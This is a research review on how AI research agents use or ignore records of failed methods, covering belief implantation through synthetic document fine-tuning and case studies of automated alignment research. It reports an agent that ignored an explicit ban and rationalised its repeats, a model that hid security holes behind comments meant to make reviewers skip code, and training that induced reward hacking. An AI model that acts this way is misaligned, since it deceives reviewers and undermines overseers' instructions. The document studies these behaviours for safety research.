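Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called anti-persistence, in which the agent stores the full log and outcome of every task but no interpretation of them. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the logs of similar tasks. It can use them directly or write guidance from them, which it discards after the task. A selection procedure chooses among these options according to what has worked on similar tasks.

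They tested the method on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science, with three language models. Averaged over the nine combinations of task type and model, agents with anti-persistence succeeded in 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only logs, 49.0% for those that stored only lessons, and 49.3% for those that stored both.

In a more direct comparison, agents wrote guidance in the same way but either kept it or discarded it. Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of household chores when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the guidance also helped both models with shopping, by 12 and 7 points respectively.

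One kind of guidance came from failures. The agent read up to five failed logs, plus one successful log for contrast if there was one, and wrote rules of the form "do NOT do X because Y". When the researchers made Qwen3-Coder-Next use a single kind of guidance for every task, these rules were not the best choice on either of the two benchmarks. Plans drawn from successes did best on chores, and action patterns drawn from successes did best on shopping. The selection procedure still chose failure rules for between 14% and 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The rules may have helped with some tasks, but part of that share arose because the procedure was designed to try every option.

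The reason for such a rule can matter more than the rule itself. In a worked example by Wang and colleagues, an agent has to heat an egg, and one of its rules is not to search the cupboards for the microwave, because the room's description already lists it. If the description did not list a microwave, searching might be right. An agent that writes new rules from the logs has a chance to notice this, but an agent that inherits only "do not search the cupboards" does not.

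Storing screened lessons did not reliably help either. On the shopping tasks, having a stronger model screen each lesson before storage raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for agents that stored only lessons. But when the researchers gave the screened lessons to agents using anti-persistence, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers report no uncertainty estimates for these figures.

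The performance results are better supported than the proposed explanation for them. Wang and colleagues found that lessons derived from apparently harmful ones were more likely to look harmful in most of the settings they examined, but they say this association cannot establish a cause. The simulated environments never changed, so the experiments do not test out-of-date records.

Logs go out of date, and an agent that reads five old records of self-criticism failing may write the same discouraging rule again. But a log can also show details that a one-line lesson usually omits, such as which model the researchers used and what its drafts looked like. From these, a stronger agent might notice that the old model never followed the instruction to criticize its drafts. However, the agent would have much more to read, since months of research produce far longer logs than a simulated chore.

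### Agents that give up without a record

An agent may neglect a good option even when no record discourages it. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan et al., 2026) tested models in four simulated settings whose rules they had to discover by trial and error. In one, the agent has to turn on a set of lights, but switching one light can change others according to hidden logic. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded in 44% of attempts, compared with 82% for people. Leading models solved nearly all of these puzzles when given the rules, so the difficulty was in discovering the rules.

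The researchers then read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and categorized what had gone wrong. Some runs fell into more than one category.

| Problem | Failed runs, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives properly | 38 |
| Gathered useful information but did not use it later | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite being told they had failed | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

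The first problem resembles over-deference and the third resembles under-deference. Since 38 and 13 add up to more than 47, at least four runs had both. A developer who sees an agent repeating failed actions therefore can't assume that it is also willing to explore. Extra time helped little, as most models' success levelled off after an early phase. If research agents behave the same way, more compute alone will not lead them to retry abandoned methods.

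These counts come from one model, which newer ones have replaced, and the proportions may have changed. The setup may also have made the second problem worse, because agents could see their earlier actions and the results but not their earlier reasoning. The study is still a useful warning about interpreting a low retry rate. An agent may ignore a method because it is recorded as a failure in its notes, or because the agent tries few methods of any kind. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with agents that have no notes.

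### A test with a failed research idea

None of these experiments gives an agent a failed research idea that has since become workable. A direct test would need one, and could use the self-criticism note.

Experimenters would first establish that self-criticism fails on an old, small model and works on a newer one, using enough data to be confident of both results. They would then divide agents into four groups and ask all of them to reduce the newer model's tendency to agree with its users' mistakes. The wording and figures below are invented.

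| Group | What the agent reads about self-criticism |
|---|---|
| No record | Nothing |
| Bare record | "Asking the model to criticise its draft does not help." |
| Record with scope conditions | The bare record, plus "Tested on a small model that followed the instruction in 30% of drafts." |
| Record with a revisit trigger | The bare record, plus "Test again on any model that finds planted errors in its own drafts more than half the time." |

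The main measure would be how often agents with a record retry self-criticism, compared with how often agents without one try it on their own initiative. If agents with a bare record test it much less often, the difference is an estimate of how much the record reduces testing of a method that now works.

Retries use computing, so the agents' notes should also describe several other methods that failed on the old model and still fail on the new one. Retrying any of these is wasted work. A revisit trigger that raised the retry rate from 20% to 60% for self-criticism, but only from 20% to 25% for the other methods, would be a clear improvement. If it raised both rates to 60%, it would only have made the agents less deferential in general. Agents should have enough computing to test only a few of the methods, since Nakayashiki's results suggest that they choose quite differently when checks are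 plentiful.

The records of the other methods need the same kinds of added detail as the self-criticism record. If the new model met only the trigger for self-criticism, the experiment would mostly measure whether agents follow instructions. Some methods that still fail should therefore have triggers that the new model also meets. An agent that follows those triggers will waste some retries. This would also happen in practice, because whoever writes a trigger has to guess what would make a method work.

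A second round could give agents the same notes but ask them to improve the old model, on which every recorded method still fails. Agents that pay attention to the conditions under which a method failed should test self-criticism less often on the old model than on the new one, while agents that ignore those conditions would test it equally often on both.

The records should come from agents that tried the methods and failed, and the experimenters should edit only the details that differ between groups. As Xu and colleagues found with their calendar, a history that researchers write themselves may contain good habits that agents then copy. The experimenters also need a method whose reputation the agents have not already learned in training. If agents without a record hardly ever try self-criticism, a record cannot reduce their use of it by much, so the test will reveal little about the record's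 effect.

Such a test is affordable. About 80 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between retry rates of 20% and 40% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Four groups and two models would require 640 runs, which would cost about $56,000 at four hours each and the $22 an hour that Anthropic reported for its agents. Asking agents only which experiments they would run would be much cheaper, but an agent may list a method in its plan and never test it.

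The test requires experimenters to know which methods work, so it suits empirical alignment research where results can be measured reliably. For conceptual research, they could use an argument that experts once rejected and later accepted, and see whether agents reconsider it. Suitable examples would be hard to find, and if a model was trained after the experts changed their minds, its training data might already include the answer.

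## Experiments that train models on recorded claims

In the experiments above, the agent could reread the record it relied on. When a model learns a record through training, there is no text to reread, so researchers have to infer the record's influence from the model's behaviour. They mainly study this through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they generate thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, train a model on them, and test whether it then acts on the claim. They mostly use false claims, because a model that acts on one has probably learned it from the documents.

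### How the method works

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure they used at Anthropic. They start with a long description of a world in which the claim is true and extract its key facts. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks. It then outlines documents of each type, writes them, and revises them to agree with the description. The researchers usually produce about 40,000 documents and continue training a finished model on them, as if they were part of its original training text.

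The researchers trained models on twelve false claims. Four concerned events after the model's training data ended, four concerned earlier events, and four were plainly false, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a harder comparison in which the model read the true and false accounts together and reasoned about which was right. The models came to act on all but the most implausible claims. They were least likely to stick to a false claim in the comparison. After training on documents about a false law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem but rejected the law when shown both accounts.

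A model can also act on a claim that it rejects when asked. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore this" comment, then told it to hide security holes in users' code. The model nearly always rejected the claim in the comparison, but it sometimes added such comments anyway. Putting the claim in the system prompt had a similar effect, so the gap does not arise only from training. Likewise, an agent could give a sensible answer when a supervisor asks whether self-criticism is hopeless, yet never try it.

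Synthetic documents are a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least for news. Wang and colleagues collected real articles about events after the model's cutoff and compared them with the same amount of synthetic text. The model learned about equally well from both.

### How firmly models hold an implanted claim

A model might repeat a claim without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. For comparison, they tried putting the claims in the system prompt, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions, and editing the model's weights directly.

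Training and prompting both affected how models handled related tasks, while direct editing mostly failed to. For the cake claim, these tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Such indirect tests are the most relevant to failure records because an automated researcher often has to decide which experiments to run and seldom has to answer a direct question like "does self-criticism work?"

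Models were much harder to talk out of a claim when they had been trained on it than when they had been given it in a prompt. When a second model argued against a claim for four turns, prompted models often gave it up, but trained models kept most claims that were not plainly false. Telling a trained model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles lowered its belief in the claim only slightly.

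Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers had a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, or pieces of words, before it answered. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Current research agents reason for much longer, and developers may train them to question their assumptions, so this result may not hold for them. But larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, across a range of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

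Failure records are probably among the easier claims to implant. Slocum and colleagues found that training worked best on claims to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability, and a report that a research method did not help is rarely surprising.

Models may not learn to treat many recorded failures as settled, because claims in these experiments typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and few abandoned alignment methods have been written about that much. But many of those claims contradicted something the model already knew, whereas the training text may contain nothing that contradicts a report of an obscure failure. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly increased the claim's influence on related reasoning. A failure described in papers, surveys and forum threads may therefore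 shape an agent's plans more than one described only in many copies of the same abstract.

Training a model on a claim can also change its beliefs about other things. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always change related ones much. An agent that has learned that self-criticism fails might also underrate similar untested methods.

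### Whether a qualifier survives training

If a record says that a method failed on small models, a model trained on it might learn that the failure occurred on small models, or only that the method failed. The closest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who attached warnings to the training documents and changed the documents' apparent sources.

| Change to the training text | Effect on belief in the false claim |
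|---|---|
| Notice that the document is synthetic and meant to mislead models | Weaker belief in plainly false claims, little or no change for plausible ones |
| The same notice, plus a list of what is false | Much the same |
| Real institutions, invented ones, or none | No clear difference |
| Everyday language instead of technical terms | Weaker belief in some tests |
| Instruction to pretend the claim is true, in documents | No belief in plainly false claims, partial reduction for others |
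| Instruction to pretend the claim is true, in chats | No lasting belief |

The model easily recognised the marked documents as false when the researchers asked about them, yet training on them still implanted the plausible claims. The researchers suggest that the instruction to pretend worked because training then changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

If models learn from research papers as they do from these documents, adding "superseded" to an old paper will do little to stop the next model from learning its conclusion. A new paper reporting that the method now works would probably do more, because it adds competing text. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when claims in the training data conflict, which one a model learns depends partly on how often each appears.

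A scope condition such as "on models below 7 billion parameters" is part of the claim, whereas these notices contradicted the documents below them. The experiments did not test scope conditions, but their transcripts suggest that models can retain details. A model trained on an invented theory of financial trading repeated the theory's supporting evidence, including a supposed analysis of 14 million trades between 2019 and 2023. The researchers had based every document on one description and found that consistency with it made training more effective. A model might also retain a size limit if most documents repeated it. In the real literature, a paper may state the size of the model while the surveys that cite the paper omit it.

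Claims about software often have conditions, since a command that is right in one version of a library may be wrong in the next. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites research in which leading models wrote correct code for a specified version only 48% to 51% of the time. Some of these errors may have had nothing to do with versions, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model will apply a condition correctly just because its training text contained it.

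Models also seem to track poorly where and when they learned something. Changing the institutions made no clear difference, so a failure described in a casual forum post might influence a model as much as one in a careful paper. But all the documents agreed, so the experiment did not test which source a model would favour when sources conflict. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models can learn to prefer sources that look reliable.

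Models trained on documents about recent events still declined about 20% of open questions about those events, on the grounds that they happened after the models' knowledge cutoff, compared with about 50% for models without this training. An agent that misjudges how recent its knowledge is may also fail to discount an old experiment for its age.

### Outdated programming interfaces

Ordinary training can leave a model with outdated knowledge, even when nobody deliberately implants it. Old code is one example. Developers deprecate a command in a programming interface when they advise against using it, often because a replacement exists. Models may keep recommending the old command because their training text contains so much code that uses it.

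*When LLMs Lag Behind* cites an earlier study in which 25% to 38% of the relevant commands that models wrote for eight Python libraries were deprecated. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) reports 37.4% for GPT-3.5, but that model is now very old and newer ones may do better. The same paper cites a finding that only 22% of deprecated uses are ever moved to the replacement, so old code stays available for training. Records of failed methods are likely to persist too, since researchers have little reason to revise a paper about a method they have dropped.

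*When LLMs Lag Behind* reports gains of up to 13.5% from putting current documentation in the prompt when models work with Rust interfaces they had not seen before, but warns that a model may still not follow the correct documentation. Corrections made while the model is working also have to be repeated. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that they leave the outdated knowledge in the model, so it can return in the next session.

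Experiments with implanted claims show that a correction's effect also depends on how the model receives it. When Wang and colleagues put the true account in the system prompt, the model reversed its multiple-choice answers, but its answers to open questions changed much less. Slocum and colleagues got a stronger effect by presenting the true account as a web search result, which substantially reduced the model's belief in the false claim.

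The search result was persuasive whether or not it was true. When the researchers gave an untrained model a false account in the same way, it moved towards the false claim about as much as trained models had moved towards the truth. A recent paper reporting that self-criticism now works could therefore override what an agent learned in training, even if the paper is wrong.

### Training text about AI

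Much alignment research describes AI systems, so a model that trains on it also learns about systems like itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of discussion about how AI behaves. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

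Other experiments find that training a model on descriptions of behaviour can change how it behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, but they could make it more or less common, depending on what they claimed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different statement of intended behaviour, and then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values.

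Such training does not always have the intended effect. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers generated about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people saw reward hacking (exploiting flawed scoring) as useful for alignment. They wanted to prevent a model that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned more generally. According to the paper's title, this did not work.

These studies examine how models behave, but they do not measure which experiments a model would choose to run. They also raise the possibility that recording what AI systems cannot do could make later systems worse at it. For example, the failure record "Models cannot find errors in their own drafts" describes the kind of system that will train on it. If this text made a new model worse at finding its errors, a retry of self-criticism would fail and appear to confirm the record. This is speculative,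 because an effect on behavior may not extend to ability. Experimenters could test it by training copies of a model on opposite claims about error-finding and giving them the same drafts to correct.

### Tracing and correcting a record

A record in the prompt is usually easier to trace. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) measured how often a model acted on a false claim in its prompt without mentioning where the claim came from. An unmodified Qwen3-8B did this for only 9% of simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it almost always named the prompt as its source.

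The researchers then trained the model on documents about other false claims, showing each claim in the prompt before its document, to make the model treat anything in that position as its own knowledge. After training on 100 claims, it did so for 65% of questions about new claims, and after 10,000 claims, for 86%. In two sample answers, the model also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. Whether a model treats a claim in its prompt as coming from a source or as its own knowledge therefore depends partly on how developers have trained it.

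Even after the special training, models that had only read a claim in the prompt gave it up under repeated questioning more often than models trained on documents about that claim.

| What a supervisor wants to do | Record in the agent's notes | Record in the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source | Check which document the agent read | Search the training data, if it is available; the agent's own account may be invented |
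| Correct the record | Change the entry once for all later agents | Retrain the model, or supply new evidence in every session |
| Add a scope condition | Write it in the entry | Put it in many training documents and test whether the model learned it |

Notes have the advantage in every row, and Slocum and colleagues' web-search result suggests that they can often override a trained claim. But if training has made an agent unlikely to think of a method, an entry about that method will help only if the harness shows it to the agent.

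### From beliefs to research choices

An agent can accept that a method once failed and still choose to retry it. The implanted-claim studies mostly measure whether a model believes a fact, and even belief is hard to define. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check.

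Synthetic training may also exaggerate the influence of a record. It uses thousands of documents on one subject, whereas a failure report in ordinary training data is a tiny part of a much larger and more varied collection. Slocum and colleagues found that their models mentioned the implanted subject more often than usual, even in response to distantly related questions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists further drawbacks that other researchers have found, including less realistic behaviour and damage to the model's abilities.

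A more direct experiment would measure both what the model learned and what it then did. Researchers could take an obscure method that fails on small models but works on large ones, and prepare three sets of documents reporting the failure. The first set would never mention that the failure is limited to small models, the second would mention it in every document, and the third would mention it in one document out of ten, as a literature full of careless summaries might. They would train a separate copy of the model on each set and keep another copy, trained on none of them, for comparison.

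The researchers would ask each copy which models the failure applies to, then give it a larger model and enough compute for a few experiments. If a copy states the size limit correctly but tries the method less often than the untrained copy does, it retained the condition through training but didn't properly apply it when choosing what to try. If it cannot state the limit, the condition was lost before it made that choice. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 to generate 40,000 documents for a claim, so three sets for each of ten methods would cost about $2,400, not including training and running the agents.

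## What automated researchers have done with records of failure

Research agents have run well over a thousand alignment experiments with access to records of earlier attempts. Nobody designed these projects to measure deference to those records, and none reports a retry rate. But they show which methods the agents chose, which failures they repeated, and sometimes the reasons they gave.

### The records in Anthropic's harness

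In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study in which teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The ten kinds of behaviour included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes).

Before the five research agents start, four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey. Each librarian covers one area, such as general safety training or the causes of the behaviour in question. Each survey entry gives a method's objective, the settings needed to reproduce it, and a note on when it would or would not help. The research agents can add entries later. During the sycophancy run, one of them added a method for protecting a model's general abilities and noted that it suited models of about 2 billion parameters.

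An entry of this kind describes a method and how to use it, though it can include a scope condition. An approach that somebody tried and abandoned will probably appear only if a librarian thinks it deserves a recipe.

Failures enter the record once the research agents begin work. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of scores, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its first choice as a short paper. A monitoring agent checks the code, the research agent trains the model, and a separate program scores it. The result then goes into the agent's memory file, and both the result and the code go to the team's forum. A team works for up to 48 hours or until its scores stop improving. Chen and colleagues report that the teams produced between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour.

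The short papers make unusually good failure records because a later reader can find out exactly what failed. An agent has to finish its paper before it sees any result and cannot change the paper afterwards. A second monitor rejects papers that omit a detail needed to repeat the experiment, such as how the agent built its training data.

The scores are easier to misread. On each benchmark, or standard test, the researchers measure how far a method closes the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then combine the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore gets the same overall score as a method that does nothing. The agents also see the separate results, but an agent that copied only the overall score into its notes would record a promising method as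 a complete failure.

Trials are cheap because each method gets only about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and an agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would spend about $960 on model calls, or a little over $6 for each of 150 methods, plus the cost of the GPUs. The human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour, so $6 would pay for less than three minutes of their time.

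Retesting takes far more compute on larger models. In each of two further runs, twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece spent a week training models. They completed 340 scored submissions with 32-billion-parameter models and 227 with 72-billion-parameter models, or up to 47 and 71 GPU-hours per submission.

### Why the agents chose the same methods

Agents working on the same behaviour mostly chose the same kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Chen and colleagues, who classified all 1,601 proposals, conclude that the dominant literature on each behaviour caused this convergence.

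Agents can follow the literature without avoiding the failures it records, and several features of the study would make them converge whatever they read. The rules banned training data from stronger models, which left the small model's own answers as the obvious source. The half-hour limit made reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, impractical. The leaderboard rewarded agents for extending the current leader's code. The agents were also copies of one model, so their errors and preferences were probably correlated before they read anything.

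Methods counted together in these percentages can also vary, since two proposals can both count as training on the model's own answers and still differ a good deal. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of methods used activation steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activity, to build a less sycophantic version of the model for the original to learn from.

On two behaviours, complying with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) and concealing uncertainty, the agents mostly began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. About halfway through, they switched to preference optimisation because it was scoring better. They were evidently willing to abandon their early choices, but some agent had to try the alternative before the others could see that it scored better.

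The methods that agents considered and rejected would be better evidence of over-deference. Each agent ranked several methods before choosing one, so the logs may show whether it dropped any because of an earlier failure. Chen and colleagues do not report why agents rejected methods.

One human researcher's proposal for making Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, more honest under pressure avoided preference optimisation because it had backfired elsewhere. In one published case, it had cut the rate at which a model refused requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, but that model had 8 billion parameters and the problem was refusals rather than honesty. The caution was still reasonable, since making any one benchmark worse would reduce the overall score to zero, and this was the best human proposal for deception. But avoiding preference optimisation produced no evidence about whether it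 would have failed on the new problem.

Another experiment on sycophancy suggests that a failure can depend on the rest of the method. When the researchers allowed only supervised fine-tuning, agents free to build their own training data closed at most 4.5% of the gap, while agents restricted to public data closed 6.0%. An agent could have concluded that building its own data was a waste of time. The researchers then also allowed an objective that trains a model to match the word-by-word probabilities of a copy of itself. With this objective and the freedom to build data, the best method closed 18.7%.

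Chen and colleagues suggest that self-generated data helps only when the objective can use it. This explanation is uncertain because they did not test the new objective with public data alone, and each figure comes from one run. If the explanation is right, "self-generated data does not help" would have been an accurate record that became outdated when another part of the method changed, even though the model, the task and the amount of computing stayed the same.

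### Shared findings and different starting points

To see which parts of the harness mattered, Chen and colleagues removed some of them and repeated the sycophancy run.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best of the first 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and survey, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

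Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points, and removing the survey from runs without internet access lowered it by nearly nine. But agents with a survey also scored six points higher without internet access than with it, which is most likely chance. Each row of the table is a single run, and the researchers found that repeating a run under the same conditions could change the score by more than these differences. The forum and survey also contain successes, so even a reliable gain would not show that agents benefited from reading about failures.

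*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found a clearer benefit from giving agents different starting points. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using the model's internal activity or reweighting its training data.

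Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with lower scores than agents with assigned directions, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks and did not find the same benefit. They compared teams that received no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each type. At first, teams with different ideas were about as varied as if they had split their work equally among nearly four kinds of method, compared with nearly three for teams with a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were about as varied as one that uses a single kind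 of method 92% of the time. Neither type of human guidance improved the final score.

The agents' starting points may explain the difference. The April agents received vague directions, while the August agents received complete proposals. Wen and colleagues had found during development that giving agents specific ideas in advance worked much worse than giving them vague directions. The August agents also shared a literature survey, which may have led them back to the same methods.

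Wen and colleagues also compared ways to share findings. Copying every finding into each agent's own workspace worked better than keeping them in a database that agents searched. Agents mostly searched the database by keyword, so they found what they already knew to look for, while agents with local copies could browse. This could matter a lot for abandoned methods, because an agent that never thinks of a method such as self-criticism won't search for notes about it. The researchers did not test their observation about sharing at full scale.

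Their report includes two failures that would make good entries in such a collection. Reinforcement learning and in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt, mostly failed on their small models, but they think both might work on more capable ones. One of the agents' best methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect the problem was how they obtained the model's judgements, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them. A later agent could act on either explanation, but a leaderboard that stored only the scores would leave both out.

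According to Wen and colleagues, the agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is encouraging, but the agents had not read a record calling those directions failures, so the researchers' pessimism could not have discouraged them.

### Requiring new ideas

Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the search directly, with one extra run on sycophancy and one on power seeking. In these runs, an agent could train a model only if a judge, another language model with web access, rated its proposal above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was. Agents whose proposals scored too low could submit new ones without limit.

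The winning methods were rated more novel than those from the ordinary runs (64 against 39 for sycophancy, and 66 against 42 for power seeking), and they did as well or better on the benchmarks. The researchers then tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversation. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

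A novelty requirement is poorly suited to reopening dead ends. The judge has to look for earlier work that undercuts a proposal's claim to be new, and a recorded dead end is earlier work. If an agent proposed self-criticism for a stronger model, the judge might rate the proposal low because somebody had already tried the method, even if the old result no longer applied. A harness meant to support both new ideas and retries would need a separate allowance for retries.

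### An agent that ignored a ban

Agents at Amazon made the opposite mistake. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book recommendation system. Each agent worked from a file of instructions and past findings.

The system that used less compute sorts books into groups of similar titles, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. The file contained a warning that training for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) made the model fit its training data too closely, and an instruction not to test this again. The agent still tested 100 epochs at least six times over several runs, and it failed each time. The agent justified such repeats by reasoning that "this time the context is different".

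Sometimes the context really was different. The engineers moved to a larger dataset during the project, and more data usually reduces this kind of overfitting, so one new test after the change would have been reasonable. But two runs always differ in some way, so an agent can use this excuse to retry any number of times unless it has to say which difference matters and why.

Before keeping design choices that had worked in early runs, the engineers retested them on the larger dataset, but they describe no similar check for settings that had failed. The agent's disobedience was wasteful, but it may have provided some evidence that the ban was still justified.

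The second system produced the data used to find books a customer might buy next. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost about 760 times as much. The agent ran more than 60 experiments and lost roughly five of them, or between 45 and 95 hours of computing, to settings already recorded as failures. In one run, it used the same forbidden file operation six times across four experiments.

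Chandran and colleagues blame the agents' limited working memory, the lack of a record of negative results that carries over between runs, and a tendency to rationalise. A record alone was not enough, because the agents ignored an explicit ban on 100 epochs. Xu and colleagues' calendar agents similarly ignored a standing instruction. A better-organised collection of failures, such as Wang's bank of negative knowledge, would also need a way to show the agent the relevant entry when it is about to repeat the mistake.

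In the same deployment, the agent also had trouble changing direction. In the expensive system, it spent five experiments on ever smaller gains from one way of combining its data. A critic agent, which stepped in only when progress stalled, then told it the problem was how it represented the books. Over the next three experiments, the share of cases in which the system's six suggestions included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, and later reached 6.90%. In the cheaper system, people made the equivalent changes between runs.

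Chandran and colleagues conclude that the agents work well within an approach but need an outside push to leave it. They acknowledge that they added the critic partway through the project, so further experiments might have produced some of the gain without it. In one exception, an agent working on something else noticed that the system covered only about 17% of the books and, without being asked, devised a way to include the rest.

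### Six approaches rejected in fourteen hours

The projects so far gave agents a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave them open questions from two unpublished papers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model calls, and more for GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both.

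One question was how to detect when a certain kind of model is receiving data that differs from what it was built to handle. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

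A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the leap. Suppose each of the six approaches had a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, and each test was so small that it would miss a working approach 70% of the time. An approach that failed its test would still have about a 15% chance of working. If all six failed, the chance that at least one worked would fall only from 74% to 62%.

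In effect, the agent wrote its own failure records and then treated them as settled. A later agent reading the paper would find a claim of impossibility based on a handful of small experiments. If it mistook that claim for a proof, it would look for a false premise in the argument, though the sensible response would be to run a larger test.

The agent had many chances to reconsider. Its AI reviewers repeatedly rejected its drafts, and it added qualifications and narrowed its claims in response. It could also have started a fresh assistant that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents rarely used assistants this way. The session crashed and restarted 14 times, and each time the agent resumed from its own project files. Rereading its earlier conclusions may have reinforced them, although the agent working on the other question restarted only five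 times and had the same difficulty.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, others to "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent held on to a conclusion after it had reason to doubt it. Deferring too much to its own records would be a form of lock-in, but an agent that had no better idea would need a different remedy. The task may also have contributed, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had no answer.

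The team used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to study the question about changing data again. That agent spent most of its money trying out hypotheses, began a larger test of one too late, and also reported a negative finding. The problem is therefore not unique to one model, but two research questions are a small sample.

### Small settings and broad directions

Amazon's agent ignored a written ban, Anthropic's agents converged on methods from the literature, and Kirgis and colleagues' agent stood by a conclusion it had reached too quickly. One possible explanation for all three is that agents respond mainly to whatever is most prominent when they make a choice.

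An agent adjusting a training run can see its latest results. If the model is still improving after 50 epochs, 100 looks like the natural next step, and the ban on it is one line in a long file the agent read earlier. When the agent chooses a broad direction, it has no such results. It starts from the survey, the leaderboard and what it learned in training, which mostly feature methods that worked. Nothing in its current work suggests trying an abandoned method, so it never has to decide whether to overrule the record.

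If this is right, agents would repeat fewer failed settings if the harness showed them the relevant record when they were choosing what to run. Xu and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their instruction worked when it was next to the request. Agents would also try abandoned directions more often if the harness listed them among the candidates.

A simpler explanation is that agents prefer small changes. Moving from 50 to 100 epochs changes one number, while a new direction means giving up an approach that already produces a respectable score. This preference would lead to the same pattern even if agents never read a failure record. The amount of code to change can't be the whole reason, because the agent in Amazon's expensive system rewrote its entire training script for every experiment and still kept to one approach.

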